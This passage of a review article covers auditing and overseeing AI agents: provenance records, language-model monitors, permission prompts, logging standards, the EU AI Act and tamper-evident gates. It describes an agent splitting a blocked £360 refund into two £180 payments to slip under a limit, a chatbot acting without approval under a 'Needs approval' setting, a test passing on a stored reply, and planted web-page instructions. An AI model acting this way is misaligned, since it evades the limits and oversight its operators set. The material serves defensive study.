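- the identity, hash, trust level and sensitivity of everything that went in
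- the same details for everything that came out
- the checks the harness ran, their results, and the constraints still in force
- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie together the saved states of the outside system, the history, the memory and the model server

The details of inputs and outputs help most in finding the cause of a failure. When an output of one transfer becomes an input of another, it keeps the same identifier, so an auditor can trace it back through the log. DeFA has to infer these links from the text and can get them wrong.

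The count of uses matters because an agent can make two payments under one approval. If entry 9 in the Halden Cycles run had timed out, the agent might have retried the refund under the team lead's existing approval. The approval field alone would show both payments as approved, but a count of two would show that the agent had used her approval for one more payment than she had agreed to.

Shah and Kathrotia work through a chain of five events:

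1. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that the harness compacts the prompt, and the summary drops one of the user's constraints.
3. Content from the page enters the agent's long-term memory.
4. In a later session the harness loads that memory, and the agent takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the files, but the model server keeps its cache from the session.

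An auditor would probably start with the prohibited action. A log of that session's tool calls shows what the agent did but not why, because the agent read the web page in an earlier session. The fuller record shows that the action's inputs included the loaded memory, that this memory came from the web page, and that the page was labeled untrusted. The compaction record lists the constraint that disappeared, and the rollback record shows that nobody reset the cache.

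### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built the record into a working harness and compared it with two simpler logs on 240 runs. Half the runs were harmless, though they included compactions, clean rollbacks and actions that needed approval. Each of the other 120 runs contained a planted fault from one of six families, with 20 runs per family: outside text with a false claim about its source, constraints that compaction dropped, memories that lost their limits, approvals that the agent reused after a rollback, rollbacks that left the server's cache in place, and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions.

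Lifecycle traces follow OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, and record the stages of a run. A tool log contains only tool calls.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Cause located in faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full record, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
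| Full record, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle traces contained no lasting record of approvals, so the check flagged legitimate actions as unauthorised. They also missed most of the changes inside the harness. Ordinary code solved 110 runs, and the model checks solved another eight. In the faults that ordinary code missed, a summary had lost a constraint by paraphrasing it but had kept every exact identifier.

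The researchers then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered:

| Fields removed | Cause located |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Before-and-after details of rewritten text | 83.3% |
| Approvals and identifiers of saved states | 65.0% |
| Identities and labels of inputs and outputs | 48.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the record, and each family of faults breaks something the record was built to capture. For example, a counter of uses exposes reused approvals, and a cache identifier exposes leftover caches. The test therefore shows that these fields are sufficient for finding these faults, and removing groups of fields shows that the method needs each group to find some of them. Neither result shows how often a company would find the cause of a real failure. DeFA scored 80.3% on planted errors and 52.7% on Who&When, which suggests that natural failures are harder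 to diagnose, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. Shah and Kathrotia accept that their record still needs testing on live systems.

None of the 120 harmless runs triggered a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day might have to look into 250 false alarms daily.

None of the six fault families was a lost reply from an outside service, like the timeout in the Halden Cycles run. Faults in tools deserve more tests of this kind. Shah and Kathrotia describe ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but false data with no error code, because they trusted the data.

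Recording adds little time. Seven of the eight transfers each took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record and check with ordinary code, and the eighth, compaction, took 81.6. Checks that use a model take longer, but nobody has yet measured how much longer, or how many real losses they catch.

### Picking out the decisions worth checking

A complete record still leaves a person with the problem of where to look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can help by acting as monitors that point out an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them. A decision is consequential if it affects the goal, a constraint or the meaning of the result enough that the user should check it. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples:

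- **SpecGAP:** the researchers deleted conditions from a task description. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap:** they changed five documented behaviours in each program so that the existing tests still passed. The monitor must find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace:** they cut real SWE-chat sessions just before the user objected to something. The monitor must name the decision that drew the objection.

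Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, acted as monitors and judged the material twice, first in its original form and then as what Sun and colleagues call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. To build the graph from a trace, ordinary code sorts the entries into units, each made up of a demand, the actions that followed and the agent's response. It groups the units by task and keeps a pointer from every item to the original entry. For a program, the units are conditions, operations and results.

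| Set and measure (0 to 1) | Original material | Behaviour graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finds the missing conditions | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: understands the changes | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: names the decision | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cites at least one correct entry | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

(Each range runs from the weakest of the eight models to the strongest.)

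FeedbackTrace is the most relevant set for a company that wants to review its agents' runs. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited a correct entry in only 61% of sessions. Results were again worse on longer sessions. For three of the models reading the original traces, the average hit rate fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third.

The graph helped every model find evidence in FeedbackTrace, by 3 to 12 percentage points, but it was less consistent in helping them name the decision. Finding the right entry and understanding why it matters are different skills, as the experiments with people also suggested. In the Halden Cycles run, such a graph would group the request, the blocked £360 refund and the two £180 payments. The monitor would still have to recognise that splitting the refund might get around the rule.

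Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's test of a connection to an outside service passed only because it reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when the review was in place. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it took an old billing query as proof of payment. The five cases illustrate how the method works but are too few to measure its benefit.

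The scores are little help in estimating how much work the monitor would create for reviewers. Each FeedbackTrace session in the main test contained something a user had objected to, and a session counts fully toward the hit rate if the monitor cites one correct entry, even if it also cites several wrong ones. Most refund runs would contain nothing to object to, so a company would first need to know how often the monitor raises an objection to such runs.

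### Errors that agents correct themselves

Many errors recorded in a log had no effect on the outcome because the agent corrected them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs, including document and spreadsheet editors. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, though different agents did the two kinds of task.

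Among the desktop agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had noticed the error.

Recovering from some errors was no better than recovering from none. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This is a correlation, and easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely. But it fits the TRAIL finding that failed runs often contain several errors, any one of which may have been enough to cause the failure.

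Duan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor should step in mainly when an agent is unlikely to recover. Their predictor caught between 59% and 75% of uncorrected errors, depending on the model. Waiting two steps to see whether an agent recovers is sensible when it has clicked in the wrong box, but it is a poor policy for payments and emails, because the money or message may have gone by then.

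Under their definition, an agent can recover by finding a valid alternative path to its goal, but validity can also be hard to judge for company tools. When the harness blocked the £360 refund, the Halden Cycles agent immediately paid it in two parts. Someone looking only at progress towards the goal could count that as a quick recovery. Whether it was valid depends on what the manager meant by the £200 limit, which the trace does not contain.

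### When no log survives

Sometimes an auditor has an agent's answer but not its log. An employee may have copied the answer into an email or a ticket while the log stayed in another system or at another company. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing for teams of agents that jointly produce a single text.

Each agent has its own secret key. As the model generates text, the key slightly changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Readers don't notice the changes, and accuracy did not drop significantly in tests of arithmetic and school mathematics. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, scores how well the text inside it fits each agent's pattern, and looks for places where the best match changes. This divides the text into passages, each with a likely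 author.

With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It is good at showing which agent wrote what, but finding which agent caused a failure is much harder. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and used the method to restore them. A language model then identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it read the log, compared with 33.1% to 54.2% when the original names were intact. With neither names nor hidden patterns, it was right in at most 4.2% of cases. The method therefore recovers some useful information, but the model would still name the wrong agent about three times out of four, roughly as often as random guessing among four known agents.

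The company must also have the method in place before a model generates the text, and it must control how each model picks its words, which it usually cannot do with a model it rents from a vendor. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the pattern, and the researchers did not test the method against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. In *Auditable Agents*, which shares two authors with this work, Nian and colleagues say that such recovery cannot be used to check whether an agent followed a policy or to repair a record that someone has altered.

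For a refund, the surviving text would be the email to Halden Cycles. If several agents had worked on it, the method might show which one wrote the sentence promising £360, but it could not show how much the billing service paid.

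## Reviews of products, standards and laws: what is recorded and what is required

An auditor may find a full log or only the final email, depending on what the product stores by default and whether a standard or law requires anyone to store more. Two reviews from 2026 examine how products ask for permission, and the texts of the standards and laws are public.

### What approval prompts show

An approval in a log proves little unless the auditor knows what the approver saw. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask people to approve actions during a run. The review compares what each prompt asks about with what it displays:

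| What the user approves | What she sees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One command | The raw text of the command | Claude Code |
| One action | "Allow this action?", with no context | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| A change to a file | The old and new text | Claude Code, Devin |
| A plan | An outline of the steps | Devin |
| Wider permissions for the agent | The request and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI |

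Most of the products prompt people to approve one command or call at a time, and these common prompts give the least information. The products show the most detail for file changes and plans, which people approve less often.

A file comparison is useful because it shows the state before and after a change, which the team lead's prompt did not. The equivalent for billing would be a line showing that the customer's refunds for the day would rise from £180 to £360.

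Many products also offer an "always allow" button. Each click widens what the agent may do without asking, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with a way to narrow it again. An auditor may therefore find that a person approved a type of action, but months earlier and for a different job.

Fourteen products accept written rules, and how reliably a rule works depends largely on who writes it. Ordinary users write theirs in plain language, in a file that the model reads but may not follow. Developers and administrators can write rules that are enforced by separate code. If the manager had typed her £200 limit into the agent's instructions, only the model's compliance would have blocked the £360 refund. An auditor who finds the rule in a settings file still has to find out what enforced it.

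Wang and colleagues conclude that people are indispensable to agent security, partly because all 21 products keep a person involved and none relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. This is weak evidence that human oversight is reliable, since vendors may also prefer prompts because they are easy to build or shift the blame to the user. Industry practice has also changed since April. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code.

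### Repeated prompts or a hidden reviewer

Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation, which may not describe everything a product does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products directly in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They found that users mostly had a choice between frequent permission prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control.

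At one extreme, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. The agent opened Gmail without asking for permission, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

The most troubling case for an auditor involved the chatbot Claude, which had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes decided that an action was acceptable and went ahead without asking. It created an email draft in this way, and the only sign was a label in the browser's developer console marking the call as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. Users could not switch this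 behaviour off without blocking the tool or allowing it every time.

A draft does much less harm than a sent email, but the record has the same problem. An auditor who knew that the setting was "Needs approval" would reasonably assume that a person had approved the draft. A log needs to distinguish between a person's decision, an automated reviewer's decision and a standing permission, because a single "approved" field could mean any of them.

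Codex handled this better because its automated reviewer had a visible setting, which was off by default, though users could only turn it on or off for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, users who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without that access, but an old session kept it if the user reopened it.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set their own permissions. Twelve spare users much of the work of writing rules. Eleven express rules in a formal language, which leaves less room for misreading. Twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement, either through ordinary code or by asking the user. No proposal does all three, and the nearest attempts show why this is hard. PRUDENTIA, for example, has formal rules and predictable enforcement but interrupts the user to get them. Only six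 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products did.

These findings apply only partly to company tools. The review covers permissions that each user sets for herself, but an employee should not be able to relax the £200 refund limit. For company rules like this, which must apply to everyone, the useful results are those on enforcement and visibility. The details may already be out of date because the products change quickly, and the products may also behave differently from one attempt to the next.

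### What a scan of source code can show

Researchers can inspect open-source agents more directly. The scan that Nian and colleagues use as evidence covered six projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program Agent Audit analyzed their code without running it and reported 617 possible security flaws, of which it rated 269 (44%) as critical. Tool misuse accounted for 64% of the total, mostly functions that accept input from the model without checking it.

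Nian and colleagues treat the scan as indirect evidence about audits. They argue that a tool that accepts unchecked input may have untrustworthy records, and that if agents don't authenticate each other, nobody can reliably tell which one acted. Projects that neglect basic security are also unlikely to have taken more care with audit records.

The last point is plausible, but a tool's security doesn't determine how well it can be audited. A refund tool that accepts any amount the model chooses is insecure but may log every amount correctly, while a well-protected tool may log nothing. The number of findings also depends on how much code a project has and what it is for. Coding agents are built to run commands that a model writes, so the scanner flags some of their intended behavior. Only 134 findings, or 22%, were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

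A more direct test would check whether the code around each tool call writes a log entry and which fields the entry contains. Nian and colleagues list predicting such gaps from code as an open problem. Their scan also covered no commercial products, so it provides little evidence about the software a billing department would buy.

### What MCP requires

In September 2026 the privacy association IAPP published *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by a software engineer, Duraphe. Duraphe welcomes the protocol's new support for central access control, which lets an IT department decide which agents may connect to which systems, but objects that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, which leaves companies with gaps in accountability and compliance.

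The specification largely supports this. It uses "MUST" for an obligation, "SHOULD" for a recommendation and "MAY" for an option. Model Context Protocol's rules for tools contain a single recommendation on audit logs, that clients "SHOULD" log tool usage, so an application can follow every "MUST" in those rules without keeping a log. The recommendation doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep them.

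The protocol's own logging feature would not have filled the gap, because it is a tool for finding faults and does not provide an audit trail. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), it carries diagnostic messages from a server to a client, such as a report of a failed database connection. A server may send these messages only if the client asks. They must not contain information that identifies a person, a condition that an audit log of customer emails could hardly meet. The feature is being phased out, and Model Context Protocol (2026) says it can be removed starting with the first revision published on or after 28 July 2027.

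Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to state the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but only recommends including the client's name and version. The client reports these details about itself and the protocol does not verify them, so developers should not base security decisions on them. Even when included, they identify the application, not the employee.

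Request IDs don't help much either. Every request has one, but a client may reuse it after receiving the reply. Suppose the billing service in the Halden Cycles case sat behind an MCP server. The first refund order for charge 7741 got no reply, so the retry would have needed a new ID. The server would have received two valid orders, and nothing in the protocol would have marked the second as a repeat. The tool's designer would have to add a marker, such as a reference number that stays the same when the agent retries.

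Duraphe's criticism needs qualifying, because the protocol reserves a place for a trace identifier, which a client can attach to link a call to the rest of its run. This could make up for the missing sessions, but it is optional.

The July release also made some independent logging easier. According to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requests sent over HTTP must now name the method and the tool in their headers. A gateway, a program that all this traffic passes through, can read the headers without opening the message. A server can also have selected arguments copied into the headers, but only if they are text, true-or-false values or whole numbers. A company could therefore have the gateway record each refund order and its amount in pence. That record would include the two orders for charge 7741, but not the blocked £360 refund, which never left the harness.

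A server can also request confirmation itself. It responds to a call with a request for more input, and the client repeats the call with the person's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this before an agent runs a query that would delete data. In the refund example, the billing server would then have its own record that someone had accepted the payment, but it would still rely on the client to identify that person.

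### What OpenTelemetry's conventions add

MCP now refers developers to OpenTelemetry for general monitoring. This standard describes a run as a set of spans, each recording the start, end and details of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for the details of agent operations, so that different products can produce comparable records.

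OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the number of tokens but marks the chat history sent to the model as "Opt-In", so the content of a conversation is not recorded by default. This default is sensible because it protects privacy and reduces storage costs. However, a company that never changes it may know only how much text the model read before it split the refund, not what the text said.

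The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. An auditor who searches a year of logs may need to know which version each entry follows.

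A more basic difficulty is that engineers and auditors need different information. TinyFish's commentary *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that an engineer can identify which software ran from the agent's ID, name and version. An auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, and within what limits. This difference helps explain why standard lifecycle traces did so badly in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

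Applied to the refund log, with every tool behind an MCP server, the two standards would cover the following:

| Part of the Halden Cycles log | MCP messages | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | In every call | Recorded |
| Arguments, such as £180 | In every call | Optional field |
| Time | Not required | Start and end of each operation |
| Result | In the reply, if one arrives | Optional field |
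| Blocked £360 refund | Absent, because the harness never sent it | Only if the harness creates a span for it |
| Link between the timeout and the retry | None | Both in the same trace, but not necessarily marked as a retry |
| Team lead's approval | Absent, because the harness asked her | No standard place for who authorised the action |
| Employee who made the request | Only if the call uses her credentials | Only if the company adds her identity |
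| Link between all the calls in the run | Optional trace identifier | Trace identifier |
| Self-report | Absent, because it goes to the employee | Optional content |

The MCP column shows what passes between programs, but the company still has to store it. Neither standard makes the stored record tamper-evident or sets how long it must be kept. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure how fast the billing service responds, but it can't be used to examine the disputed refund if that refund's trace wasn't kept.

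Most of the missing items are available only in the harness, so a protocol between clients and servers can reasonably leave them out. A company could add its own fields for approvals and blocked calls. But each company or vendor would then choose different names and meanings, and an auditor could not compare their logs without first translating the fields.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

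A standard's "MUST" binds only those who want to conform to it. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is law, but its duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. Those most relevant to office agents are recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocating work based on people's behaviour or traits, evaluating staff, and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Refunds, ticketing and customer records are not on the list, so these duties would normally not apply to the Halden Cycles agent.

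For a high-risk system, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | No separate duty to build logs |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs under its control (Article 19) | At least six months, for logs under its control (Article 26) |
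| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it (Article 26) |

Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore keep its logs for the full six months and still lack the field needed to settle a dispute. It is debatable whether a log without blocked calls or approvals would satisfy Article 12, but such a log would make it hard to see when an agent had nearly caused harm.

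Article 14 also requires a system to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The experiments with people suggest that a clearer display may not be enough to achieve the purpose of this requirement.

The hardest question for an agent layer is where high-risk uses begin. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. An agent with access to the ticket queue can answer "Which tickets are overdue?" and also "Rank the support staff by how well they handle tickets." The second request comes close to evaluating employees. Users can make that request without changing the software, so a company has to decide in advance which requests the agent should refuse.

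The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. On that timetable, a company whose agent screens job applicants has about a year left to prepare.

### Guidance from the United States and Singapore

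Elsewhere, official work on agents is mostly voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper imposes no duties, but proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST is seeking comment on how an agent should prove its identity, how a person can delegate authority to it, and how a tamper-proof log could connect its actions to that person's authorisation. The refund log lacks these links when the agent uses a shared service account.

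Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, gives more practical advice. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can reach and require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking that this oversight keeps working, which few product prompts help companies do. The framework is not legally binding, but companies in Singapore remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

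The Model Context Protocol's developers are also working on identity. They acknowledge in their roadmap that the protocol's authorisation rules assume a person with a browser who can give consent. The caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who isn't there, or a sub-agent that should have less authority than the agent that created it. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, reports that agent identity became one of the roadmap's five priorities in August 2026.

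### Whether companies can trace what their agents did

Duraphe writes that most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident makes them look. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* lists audit trails first among the problems companies run into when they deploy MCP. It describes work on these problems as the least defined of its four priorities, and says this is deliberate.

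These are impressions from people close to the technology, and they don't establish what share of companies could trace a disputed refund. A questionnaire would also have trouble establishing this, because many companies may assume they have the records until they need them, and so answer "yes" in good faith. It would be more informative to ask each company to pick one payment an agent made last month and produce the name of the person who authorised it.

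## Tests of designs: keeping an agent's actions legible

A company that can't trace last month's payments could change its agent's design. Researchers published tests of four such changes in 2026: moving fixed behaviour out of the prompt and into code, checking each tool call before it runs, letting users set permission rules in advance, and linking the claims in an agent's report to evidence. The tests range from an experiment with 113 people to two demonstrations by a system's own developers.

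### Moving rules out of the prompt

Developers often build a first version of an agent by writing all its rules into the prompt, such as which sources to use and what never to say, so only the model's compliance enforces them. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, rebuilt one such prototype, which answers investors' questions about large Korean companies. Their version leaves only the wording to the model:

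1. Code works out which company the question is about.
2. Code selects facts from a list of 113 approved statements, each with a link to its source. One gives Samsung Electronics' revenue for 2024 and points to the official filing.
3. The model writes an answer from the selected statements.
4. Code checks the answer's format and links, and looks for forbidden content such as advice to buy or sell.
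5. If the model's answer is missing or invalid, a template produces one from the same statements.
6. Code records the sources, the statements and the result of each check.

Ahn and Kim asked the system the same 30 questions three times with each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Check | Runs that passed, out of 270 |
|---|---|
| The record of the run has all its required fields | 270 |
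| Source links accompany the answer | 270 |
| The follow-up questions are suitable | 270 |
| The answer reveals no internal identifiers | 270 |
| The answer gives no advice to buy or sell | 270 |
| The answer uses the expected statements | 252 |
| The answer contains the required elements | 250 |
| The model's output was valid without the template | 234 |
| All of the above | 198 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Code writes the record, attaches the links and generates the follow-up questions, so the first three results mainly confirm that the code works. The next two concern the model's text, but the 30 questions were unlikely to make the models break those rules. When Ahn and Kim switched off the checks and ran the same questions with Claude Sonnet 4, it broke neither rule.

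All 72 failures involved parts that the model wrote. The system recorded each one, which helps an auditor but doesn't improve the answer. No check tested whether the approved statements were true, so if someone had entered the wrong revenue for Samsung, the answer could still have passed.

A second test is better evidence for moving rules into code. Ahn and Kim added ten questions designed to provoke a violation, such as a demand for a target price. They ran all 40 questions three times with Claude Sonnet 4 in three versions of the system.

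| Where the rules were | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In code, with a template as fallback | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| In the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| In a separate filter that could edit or refuse an answer | 0 | 4 | 88 of 120 |

When the rules were only in the prompt, the model broke one on every run with a provocative question. The separate filter also stopped these violations. Its low score for usable answers is a little unfair, because 28 of the 32 answers it withheld were replies to the provocative questions, which many companies would be happy to refuse.

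This approach requires someone to approve each statement in advance, and the agent can't use a fact that isn't on the list. It also works only for rules that code can check, such as a ban on certain phrases.

In a refund agent, code could give each refund a reference number that stays the same when the agent retries, keep a running total for each customer, and fill in the closing report's figures from the log. The employee who asked for the Halden Cycles refunds would then have seen in the report that one refund order got no reply, whatever the model wrote. But Ahn and Kim's agent only answers questions, so their results don't show how well the method works for an agent that pays out money.

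### A gate before every tool call

Other designs let the agent choose its steps but check each one before it takes effect. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that does this, which Nian and colleagues later used to argue that auditable agents are practical. The gate intercepts a tool call and extracts all the text from its arguments, including text in nested structures. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database command that deletes a table, and checks the arguments against the company's own policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. During a hold, the agent stops for up to five minutes, and the reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reason for the alert.

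Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the developers' test set. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation.

These results show that a company can build such a gate, but not that the gate makes an agent safe. The developers chose the attacks from published techniques, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a gate that misses up to 6% of real attacks could plausibly have caught them all. Aegis also can't detect calls that bypass it, such as those from a script that contacts the billing service directly.

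The delay is minor, since a model usually takes at least a second to produce its next step. Other developers report similar figures. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that policy checks take under a millisecond for typical rules. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured a working product and found medians of about 4 milliseconds to scan for sensitive content and 6 to write the audit record.

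The team lead in the Halden Cycles case took 87 seconds to approve one refund, about 10,000 times as long as Aegis's median delay. Yuan and colleagues don't report how long human reviewers took or how often they decided correctly. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a similar gate, includes a plan to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up.

Aegis would probably not have caught the split refund. A request to refund £180 contains no suspicious text, and Yuan and colleagues describe policies that check the arguments of one call at a time. A limit of £200 per call would have stopped the £360 refund but let both smaller ones through. The invented harness caught the second payment because it keeps a total for each customer. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate that also checks for seven harmful sequences of calls, but the gate was tested on actions scored separately,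 so the results don't measure how much this helps.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Aegis also signs each record and adds it to a hash chain, in which each entry's hash, or fingerprint, is calculated partly from the previous entry's hash.

Simple arithmetic can show how the chain works, though real systems use a function called SHA-256. Suppose each hash is the last three digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (amount in pounds), and the chain starts from 100. The second column shows the hashes for three entries in the refund log. The third recalculates them as if someone had changed the first amount to £180 to hide the blocked attempt to refund £360.

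| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked refund, £360 | 7 × 100 + 360 = 1,060, so 060 | 7 × 100 + 180 = 880, so 880 |
| First refund, £180 | 7 × 60 + 180 = 600, so 600 | 7 × 880 + 180 = 6,340, so 340 |
| Second refund, £180 | 7 × 600 + 180 = 4,380, so 380 | 7 × 340 + 180 = 2,560, so 560 |

If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 880 for the first entry, but the log contains 060. If the forger also corrects that hash, the second entry's hash no longer matches. Someone with full access could recalculate the whole chain, but the last hash would then be 560, and anyone who had kept a copy of the original 380 would notice. If the hashes are signed, the forger also needs the key to sign the new ones.

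This toy formula is easy to cheat, since £1,360 gives the same hash as £360. Finding such a match for SHA-256 is practically impossible.

A hash chain protects only the data included in the hash. In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, the hash covers the record's number, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, with no separate field for the gate's decision. Unless the tool-call field includes that decision, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" without breaking the chain. A company buying such a system should ask which fields the hash covers. Nian and colleagues also point out that Aegis records the program that made the call and its session, but not the full sequence of people and agents behind it.

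### What a hash chain does not notice

If someone deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still fit together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found this weakness when testing its own log. Changes to an entry were caught at that entry, but deletions from the end went unnoticed because the log didn't record how long it should be.

Entries can also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a gate that allows a $450 refund just before its database crashes. When the database restarts, the record of the refund is gone, but the shorter chain still passes every check.

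Shaw tested a gate designed to prevent this. It stores each decision permanently before answering the agent, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw ran it 70 times, 65 of them with a deliberate fault such as a database crash, a broken network connection or a full disk. A separate program kept a list of the answers it received and compared it with the chain. Over 155,946 requests, the program found a record for every decision the gate returned.

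Shaw then changed a database setting so that the gate could answer before the database had permanently stored the decision. Crashes in five runs lost seven decisions, but all five chains still passed verification. This control shows that the comparison could detect lost decisions.

The chain lists decisions, not completed actions. In 287 cases, the gate recorded a decision that the client never received. In the Halden Cycles run, such a chain would show that the gate twice allowed a refund of charge 7741, but not whether the service paid the refund twice.

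Complete records also limit speed and availability. On Shaw's laptop, the gate could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one company without long delays, enough for a billing department but perhaps not for a large retailer. When the database fails, a strict gate stops all refunds. The strict setting is optional. By default, if the gate doesn't answer, the call goes ahead and the client stores a note that it ran without a decision.

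### Permission rules that users write in advance

Users could write some of a gate's rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

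One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Outcome | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
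|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for differences between actions and their order. It was 14.5 points lower than the automated review group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

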